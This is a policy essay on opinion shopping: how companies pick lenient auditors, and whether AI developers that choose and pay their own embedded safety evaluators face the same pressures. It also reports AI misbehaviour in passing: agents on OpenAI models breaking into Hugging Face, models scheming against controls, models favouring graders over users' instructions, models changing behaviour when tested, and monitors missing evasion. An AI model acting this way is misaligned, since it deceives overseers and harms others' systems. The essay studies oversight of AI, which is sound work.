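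Checking may work even without assigning auditors. Audit firms whose readings the colleges had recently repeated became more accurate at control plants, which still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues suggest, on what they call tentative evidence, that these firms realised someone might check their work there too. If they are right, a system that lets the company choose its auditor may still provide a good part of the benefit.

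### Auditor designation in South Korea

South Korea's system for auditing company accounts comes closer to testing the effect of assignment alone, because the regulator picks the auditor but the company still negotiates the fee. The law behind it followed an accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding and took effect in November 2018. Listed companies choose their auditors for six years, and then the regulator designates one for the next three.

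The regulator also designates auditors for companies with particular risks, such as three straight years of operating losses, and for companies about to list their shares. Asia Business Daily's *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies* (2025) reports 506 designations for the 2026 financial year under the six-year rule and 724 on other grounds.

Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission Announces Amendment to External Audit Regulations* explains that the regulator assigns auditors by scoring audit firms on their number of accountants and their quality control. It gives the largest companies to the firms with the highest scores and deducts points from a firm for each company it receives. A company can ask for a different auditor. For 2023, 167 companies changed theirs this way, down from 371 a year earlier, according to Ji's *FSS Notifies Designated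 Auditors to 1,469 Companies... 55% Decrease in Re-designation Requests*.

Research on whether designation improves audits is inconclusive. Before 2018, the regulator designated auditors only for selected companies. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (2009) found smaller discretionary accruals at those companies, a sign of less distorted accounts. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* found no improvement in accruals, audit hours, modified opinions or companies' tendency to narrowly meet profit targets. The selected companies were not typical, so either result is hard to apply to companies in general.

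The newer system covers ordinary listed companies, but its results are no more consistent. Kim and Kim found that companies with designated auditors smoothed their profits less from year to year. Mun, in *Impact of Periodic Auditor Designation on Audit Quality*, found no significant effect in 980 observations from 2019 and 2020, but that is very early to judge the system. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) found that quality fell overall after designation, but improved at companies whose previous auditor had served for six years or more. Perhaps a new auditor's independence outweighs its inexperience only when the previous auditor had become too close to the company.

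A study by the Korea Accounting Association found that the improvement came mainly just before designation. According to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, discretionary accruals at companies due for designation fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, the last year under the auditors they had chosen. Auditors also tended to require more corrections to the accounts that year. As under rotation, the outgoing auditors may have been stricter because they knew a successor would read the same books. Companies said instead that auditors had stopped accepting legitimate alternative treatments.

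Ji reports a survey of 156 newly designated companies, in which respondents complained of high fees, excessive demands for documents and disagreements between the old and new auditors, and saw little gain in audit quality. Their complaints about demanding auditors are weak evidence against designation, because a company that had lost a lenient auditor would make the same complaints. Foreign investment banks, Korean pension funds and rating agencies told the regulator that designation helped make up for weak corporate governance.

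The regulator expected the disagreements between auditors. In *Financial Authorities to Establish Coordination Body for Auditor 'Opinion Discrepancies'*, Park describes a panel with an outside chair that mediates, at the company's request, when a designated auditor and its predecessor or successor disagree about past errors. Mediation may settle honest differences, but it could also pressure a new auditor to soften a correct finding.

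In 2023 the regulator decided to keep the system because it had too little data to judge the effects. Asia Business Daily's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral* reports that in September 2025 the regulator first let companies keep choosing their auditors for another three years, and that it picked these three partly because they had strong audit committees. The system will continue until at least 2028, when the regulator plans to review it from scratch.

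### The American proposal for credit ratings

After the 2008 financial crisis, American legislators considered taking the choice of credit-rating agency away from issuers of structured finance products, which are securities built from pools of mortgages or other debts. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

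The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 did not make the proposal, known as the Franken Amendment, a firm requirement. It directed the SEC to study an assignment system and left it to decide whether one was necessary or appropriate. In the resulting *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), as summarised by the law firm Orrick, SEC staff compared assignment with two alternatives: changing how agencies earn their fees, and revising an existing rule meant to help agencies rate a product even when its issuer has not hired them. The staff recommended only a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013.

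The SEC did not create an assignment system. The law did not require it to, and its staff had not recommended one. Since nobody tried the idea, its failure to become law is weak evidence of whether it would have worked.

### Objections to assignment

Assignment may give a company an auditor who does not understand its business. This hardly mattered in Gujarat, because every certified firm measured the same pollutants by the same methods. Duflo and colleagues accept that learning a client's books takes longer, and suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. South Korea now lets unlisted companies keep a designated auditor for three years instead of one or two. Its regulator also planned to give more weight to industry expertise.

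Random assignment replaces companies' good choices of assessor as well as their bad ones. In the earlier example of three honest assessors, a flawed company passes 50% of the time with the most lenient, 10% with the strictest and 30% with one drawn at random. If every flawed company would otherwise pick either the most lenient or the strictest, random assignment reduces false clean opinions only when more than half would pick the most lenient. That share would have to exceed about 63% if poor matching also lowered every assigned assessor's chance of catching a flaw by five percentage points. The calculation leaves out yielding, which assignment should also reduce, so it probably understates the benefit.

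An auditor who cannot lose the client may also have little reason to do good work at a fair price. According to Asia Business Daily's *Decision to Maintain Current Periodic Auditor Appointment System*, about half of listed South Korean companies had designated auditors by 2023. The regulator acknowledged that this had weakened competition on quality and led some auditors to demand excessive fees. It planned to discipline auditors who abused their position and to assign fewer companies to firms that sent unqualified teams.

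The approach used in Gujarat is better because the fee was fixed and auditors earned more for accuracy. This approach works when someone can cheaply repeat the auditor's measurement. It is harder to apply when the auditor has to judge whether a company will survive or whether its controls are strong enough.

Letting companies choose their auditors does not guarantee careful work either. Average audit time at listed South Korean companies fell from 2,458 hours in 2022 to 2,348 in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection*. The regulator attributed the drop to competition for clients, and in February 2026 it announced closer inspection of firms whose hours fall short.

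Audit firms or companies might also gain influence over whoever makes the assignments. The Gujarat experiment did not test this, because the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, using money raised for the study. They warn that over a longer period the staff who repeat the measurements might collude with the auditors.

South Korea had a related problem with the committee that sets standard audit hours. Some designated auditors used those hours to justify their fees. The head of the accountants' professional body nominated nine of the committee's 15 members, and ten members could hold a meeting without any of the five company representatives. In 2023 the regulator decided to cut the seats for users of accounts from four to two and remove the profession's power to nominate their holders. A random draw leaves less room for favouritism than a scoring formula, but someone still has to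 decide which firms may enter the draw.

That decision is most delicate when few firms qualify. In Gujarat, more firms volunteered than the researchers needed, probably because the fee was well above the going rate. Better pay may therefore attract more auditors where the work is fairly routine. Large companies need auditors with more staff and enough money to pay damages for a serious mistake. South Korea has allowed only its largest audit firms to be assigned to large listed companies, and critics complained that the Big Four received too many of these assignments.

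In July 2026 the regulator proposed opening those audits to mid-sized firms with top marks for quality, provided they could cover 1.5 times the standard amount of damages. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission* reports that consultation on the draft ran until 2 September. Admitting more firms would make the draw less predictable, but it could bring in weaker auditors if the quality marks are unreliable.

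## Do AI developers that choose their own assessors face the same pressures?

No regulator assigns assessors to AI developers, and no law requires a developer to have one. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that the European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work temporarily inside a company with access to its internal systems. Each developer then chose its own evaluators and negotiated terms with them.

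### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will try to make models misbehave, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Embedded evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models in training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic said many details were unsettled and no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

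Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the safety evaluation work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

That investment is less worrying than it sounds, because Accenture can use its new capacity elsewhere, and the pressure in DeAngelo's account comes from profit tied to one client. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will work with other developers too.

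Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group with a practice built around Claude, Anthropic's model, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture makes money by helping companies adopt Claude, so a damaging report on the model could reduce its sales even if Anthropic did not object to the report. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

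On the day Anthropic announced its choice, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. They wrote that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the leading developers, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet. However, Accenture has many clients outside AI who might leave after a scandal, and DeAngelo expected that risk to protect the independence of large audit firms.

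### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ.

Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against the people who control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims: that training does not encourage models to subvert their controls, that tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This is close to an attestation, since Apollo will check specific claims about OpenAI's models.

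OpenAI decides much of what Apollo can see. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), republished by Boise State Public Radio.

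Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and Transluce have stated only an intention to carry out the second assessment, so Transluce will write its first report while the more valuable access is still uncertain.

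The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor models, still depends on an agreement about scope.

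Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training and correct undesirable behaviour. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor whose client might buy it has more at stake than a fee, though the refusal counts in Goodfire's favour.

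Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

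Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. A company that is a target for theft has good reason to vet its visitors. But this power would also let OpenAI refuse a strict assessor and accept a lenient one from the same organisation, much as a company may press its audit firm for a different partner. Readers would see the same organisation's name on the report either way. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used its approval in this way.

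### The dispute over publication

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict editorial control. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

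Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

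Neither reply fully contradicts Reuters. Anthropic denied only that the description fitted all its discussions, and it openly claimed a right of approval over new evaluators. That right may be reasonable when a firm has never handled such secrets. But a new evaluator must then get Anthropic's approval for its first reports before it can hope for the freedom that established evaluators have, so it may learn early which findings cause trouble.

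OpenAI's position is easier to defend, but redaction can have some of the same effects as editing. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitoring system misses one in five attempts to evade it because it reads only part of a model's reasoning. The reason for the failures may be a legitimate secret, but if OpenAI also removes the failure rate, readers learn only that the system "has limitations". A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the developers consider vital intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

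Apollo's terms with OpenAI deal with these pressures better than most. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal solely because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo is more restricted in what it can publish from interviews. If an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a safety test, Apollo cannot publish that unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, whereas readers of a one-page attestation letter usually would not.

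Earlier engagements gave OpenAI more control. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Some results remain private. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works. Encryption protected the test questions and the model's weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. The pilot was meant to show that the method worked, so the lack of a published score is not suspicious. But the same method could support a confidential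 attestation whose readers never learn how well the model did.

### Financial audits and AI assessments

The conditions that make opinion shopping possible in financial auditing are only partly present in AI assessments, and some of the evidence is indirect. The table separates what the sources document from what one can infer.

| Condition | Audit of a listed company | Documented for AI assessments | Inferred |
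|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat income | The company pays a fee every year | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no payment from developers | Fear of losing fees affects some assessors and not others |
| Dependence on access | An auditor without enough information cannot give a clean opinion | Developers set the scope and decide what assessors see | An unpaid assessor can still fear losing access |
| Qualified assessors | Four very large firms and many smaller ones | A few dozen organisations worldwide | A developer cannot easily replace a respected assessor |
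| Room for judgement | Wide for going-concern warnings and weak controls | No agreed standards; methods still developing | Honest assessors will often disagree |
| Legal liability | Investors can sue and regulators can punish | Contracts protect developers' secrets | Publishing too much may be riskier than publishing too little |
| Visibility of a change | Public notice within four business days | Developers announced their embedded evaluators by choice | A developer could drop an assessor without telling anyone |
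| Later exposure | Bankruptcies and restatements reveal some false clean opinions | The break-in at Hugging Face became public | Bad behaviour by a model is likelier to emerge than a theft of weights |

### Access in place of fees

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But in a report quoted by NPR, it disclosed that its access to unreleased models and to free use of the companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Its staff could not do much of their work without that access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists four evaluations METR carried out in partnership with OpenAI between April 2025 and June 2026. In the same period, METR evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, which was possible because anyone can download them.

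Financial auditors also need access, but if a client withholds it, they can issue a disclaimer of opinion, which the SEC does not normally accept. An AI assessor can at most tell readers what it was not allowed to examine, if its contract permits, and the developer can still release the model.

Continued access can influence even an assessor who cares only about the public. Suppose an unpaid evaluator hopes to return to a developer four times, and on each visit has a 25% chance of finding a serious problem that nobody else would find. Those visits are worth one such discovery on average. The evaluator is now finishing a report with a harsh passage in it. It believes that publishing the passage would cut its chance of being invited back from 90% to 60%, and that a developer who refuses once will refuse all four visits. The expected cost of publishing is

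(0.9 − 0.6) × 4 × 0.25 = 0.3 discoveries.

An evaluator that thinks the passage will do less good than that will soften or omit it. The evaluator has not been bribed and may well be right about the consequences, but the reader gets a milder report than the evidence supports.

The prospect of being caught deters an evaluator from this kind of softening less than it deters an auditor from corruption, because the evaluator could explain its reasons publicly. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, have done so. They reviewed the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation, and according to Reuters they said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing important to their conclusions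 was removed apart from the redactions.

This is the best evidence that access can pressure assessors as fees pressure auditors, because it is the assessors' own admission about an actual report. It doesn't show that they reached a false conclusion or that OpenAI made any threat. They were also concerned about more than their own next invitation, since a harsh report might discourage other developers as well, whereas an auditor afraid of losing a fee doesn't usually worry about its rivals' fees.

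A developer can also reduce an evaluator's access by degrees, offering fewer days, an older model or a shorter list of employees. This is harder to do with an auditor's appointment. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four, having already reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that developers often give outsiders only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was punishing SecureBio, and a rush to release the model explains the lost day well enough. But an evaluator that did suffer retaliation might find it hard to distinguish from a rushed release.

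Access also depends on people inside the company. Before announcing the November agreements, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during outside safety work. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now tell assessors less, and the assessors will not know what they missed.

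One measure under discussion could make assessors more dependent on developers. Reuters reports that, to prevent leaks to rivals, developers have considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A large organisation could still send different people to each developer if the rule applied only to individuals. But if it applied to whole organisations, each could have embedded access at only one developer, and losing that access would leave it with none. DeAngelo's argument that other clients keep an auditor honest would then no longer apply.

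### Evaluators who publish criticism

There is a good case that these pressures are weaker than they look. METR is valuable to a developer because of its reputation for independence, and a developer that wanted only a favourable report could find a less critical evaluator. OpenAI planned METR and Redwood's review as a two-day visit, but it grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They published the conclusions they stood by and praised the access OpenAI eventually provided.

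Other assessors have also published results that a developer might have preferred to withhold. SecureBio disclosed how little time it had been given. Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly put their graders' preferences ahead of users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders.

OpenAI then signed new agreements with METR and Apollo, which counts against the simplest worry, that a developer drops any assessor who embarrasses it. Public attention may have protected them, since dropping METR a few months after the Hugging Face report would have looked bad. A developer may also respond to criticism by narrowing the next assignment instead of ending the relationship. METR did receive a narrower scope than it had proposed, which is consistent with retaliation but not good evidence of it, because OpenAI also has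 secrets to protect and limited staff time, and might have set the same limits for an assessor whose findings had all been favourable.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still have conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies and that some people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. An evaluator with no such ties might therefore lack the expertise to find problems.

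### Few assessors, uncertain standards

In financial auditing, Newton and colleagues found more opinion shopping where auditors competed closely. By that reasoning, the small number of AI evaluators should protect them from it. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Few of those could replace METR or Apollo to a sceptical researcher's satisfaction.

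Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". Scarcity gives AI assessors less leverage than it gives financial auditors, because a listed company must have an auditor, while a developer can postpone an assessment or do without it. In late September the leading developers pledged in a White House accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the accord did not specify how the reviews should work. If a binding requirement took effect and the supply of evaluators then grew, developers would have more reason to shop for a lenient assessor and more assessors to choose from.

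Evaluators also have a lot of room for honest disagreement, so a developer might find a more favourable assessor who is still honest. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. Some models also seem to recognise tests and change their behaviour. METR warned that its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR handled the results.

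OpenAI's four agreements give it little opportunity to shop for opinions directly. Each assessor is examining a different question, so OpenAI cannot collect four answers to the same question and publicise the best. But this means readers cannot check one assessor's answer against another's. A developer that chooses the questions also has less need to shop for favourable answers. According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job.

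Legal liability may even encourage assessors to stay silent. A developer has a signed contract and can sue an assessor over a leaked secret, whereas a member of the public harmed by a model would have to show that the assessor owed them a duty and that a published report caused the harm. This is an inference from the kinds of contract that Reuters and METR describe; neither reports such a lawsuit.

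Changes of assessor are easier to miss than changes of auditor. METR's public list includes no evaluation report on an OpenAI model between November 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI might have withheld access, but the gap might also have an ordinary explanation, since METR ran a separate risk assessment exercise in February and March.

Evaluations of model behaviour are most likely to be honest when outsiders can observe that behaviour. Once a developer releases a model, thousands of people can discover that it lies or ignores instructions. If agents attack another company, that company may report them, as Hugging Face did. Assessors' mistakes can also come out. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. But an evaluator who is too lenient about a model that never leaves the company is much less likely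 to be found out. According to thezvi, Transluce will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public.

### Who examines the security of the weights?

The embedded evaluations mostly cover how models behave, and OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Finding out whether a thief could copy the weights would require a separate examination. Brundage and colleagues list model theft among the risks auditors should cover, and warn against letting companies go "shopping for favorable auditors". Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so assessors already know about the concern.

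A developer's security work may involve a SOC 2 report from an accounting firm, a certificate from another body and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. The embedded agreements don't specify who does this work at each developer or whether any has replaced a firm that did it. Outside testers of models are sometimes easier to identify. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said it reported their findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant". A customer can't learn from the names of model testers who tested the security of the model weights.

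Reuters, NPR and Mother Jones describe disputes over access and publication, but no case in which a developer replaced an assessor to get a better opinion. They reported mainly on model evaluations, so their coverage is weak evidence about whether this has happened in security. Confidentiality could also hide such a case, since a security firm that lost its contract after an adverse finding might not be free to disclose the finding, or even that it had worked for the developer.

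Even without secrecy, the lack of a known case would mean little, because there are so few leading developers. Lennox's American data contain 142 apparent cases of shopping in 19,273 company-years, a rate of about 0.7%. Six companies signed the White House accord. If each had undergone one public assessment a year for five years and had shopped at that rate, there would be an 80% chance of seeing no cases.

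## Which safeguards could be applied to AI security attestations?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo annual independent audits. The comparable laws in California and New York have no such requirement, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California has instead regulated the assessors, the European Union has a voluntary code for developers, and six companies have signed an accord with the White House. Under all these measures, developers find their own assessors, and none of the American measures requires them to disclose a change of assessor.

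### The rules so far

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met the other requirements in that part of the Act.

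The developer chooses and pays the assessor, but may not make the fee depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a business relationship like the one between Anthropic and Accenture.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the assessor's methods, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead assessor must sign it. This gives readers far more information than a one-page letter would. Someone who compared two years' reports could notice a new firm or lead assessor, but not the reason for the change.

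The deadline for publication runs from the day the developer receives the report. If an assessor warns a developer that its protection of the weights falls short, the developer could therefore end the engagement before the report is ready, hire another assessor and publish only the new assessor's report. Nothing in the Act clearly forbids this or requires the developer to disclose the abandoned engagement. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, whatever its assessor concluded, but the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the rule covers.

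Redaction is another weak point. A developer may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction. The copies that state officials can demand may also be redacted. The assessor could check the redactions. Brundage and colleagues describe a case in which METR read a developer's unredacted safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

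One of two laws California passed in September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of AI controls that state law requires must be registered. An auditor may not examine its own work or have an interest likely to impair its judgement, though a reasonable fee does not count as such an interest. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a significant role at the client in the matter under examination.

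An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred assessors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the work ended. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, so an assessor who hopes to join the client next year still has a reason to please it. The report must identify anything within the scope that the assessor did not examine, and any serious gaps in access. But it goes to the client, which does not have to publish it.

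The other California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are assessors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one. The organizations may charge developers market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. They must also report each year on changes in their funding that affect their independence.

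According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must undergo independent outside evaluations, including after a model's release, if they can find qualified assessors. In return, the EU presumes that they comply with its AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. The exception for developers that can't find a qualified assessor is reasonable while there are so few, but a developer could reject a strict assessor as unqualified and then claim the exception.

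The White House accord, signed on 29 September 2026, is the least detailed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to have an independent board committee receive its reports, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Direct reports would give the committee information that managers had not filtered. However, the accord does not expressly let the committee hire and dismiss the assessor, a power that audit committees of listed American companies have by law.

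| Measure | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Independence required | Must the developer disclose a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer; fee may not depend on the result | No financial interest in either direction | No |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants one | Developer may pay; fee may not depend on the result | No operational or management dependence on the developer | No |
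| California AB 1405 | Developer | Developer may pay a reasonable fee | No interest likely to impair judgement; limits on former employees | No |
| White House accord | Developer | Not specified | "Independent", without a definition | No |

### What assessors propose

Brundage and colleagues propose going further than any of these measures. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out the audits, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but most of their proposals on independence would restrict assessors like themselves.

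They argue that stopping fees from depending on the result is not enough, because an assessor may still expect to lose future work or access if it reports a harsh finding. DeAngelo's account, in which the auditor yields to keep the client, supports them. The Illinois and Californian rules on fees therefore ban a crude form of bribery but leave in place the usual pressure to keep the client.

One proposed safeguard against opinion shopping is a standard contract. Each developer now negotiates its own terms in private, so it can favour an assessor that asks for less access or gives it more control over publication. If every assessor insisted on the same terms, developers could no longer shop for better ones, though they could still look for an assessor with more lenient judgement.

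The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025 by eight organisations including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, has taken a first step towards common terms by issuing a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators that follow AEF-1 do not accept fees that depend on the result, disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and remain free to choose their own methods and measures of success. The forum recommends AEF-1 as a baseline for contracts. A developer can still hire an evaluator that has not adopted it, but if most respected evaluators adopt it, readers may start to ask why a particular one has not.

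Brundage and colleagues also want assessors to avoid relying on any one client for a large share of their income. Other professions often cap this share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI assessors could meet such a cap while there are so few frontier developers. An assessor that earned all its income in equal shares from the six signatories of the White House accord would get about 17% from each. If each paid $1 million a year, the assessor would need more than $4 million from other work to bring every client below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher cap, or that assessors could take on clients outside frontier AI.

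They want the field to move away from fees paid directly by the developer, and they hope for progress by the end of 2026. An appendix lists other possible payers: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that use AI in high-risk sectors. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. They recommend no single model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

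An insurer's interest in accuracy extends only to the losses it covers. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer has little reason to care whether a theft of model weights would do $100 million or $10 billion of damage. If a central pool pays the assessor but the developer still chooses who it is, a lenient assessor will win as much business as before. The Gujarat experiment combined a central pool with random assignment of auditors, so it does not show that a pool would work without random assignment.

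### The dispute over licensed assessors

ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, as the sponsor of SB 813. Fathom's broader proposal would have the government set safety outcomes and license private assessors to check them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain some protection from lawsuits.

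In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that such assessors would compete on speed and cost. An assessor that did more than the government's minimum would take longer and charge more, so developers would go elsewhere. He points to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were also government-certified. If an agency's analyst refused to give a package of loans the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. Penalties came years later and never threatened an agency's survival, while an agency that refused the business would have lost market share at once.

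Scholl doubts that customers would correct this market, though they often correct similar ones. Someone buying a building does not want it to burn down, but the buyer of an AI system might prefer a lightly assessed one with more features, since other people would bear much of the harm if it went wrong. He does not expect regulators to make up for customers' lack of interest either. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000, and governments have hesitated to destroy large accounting firms when so few remain.

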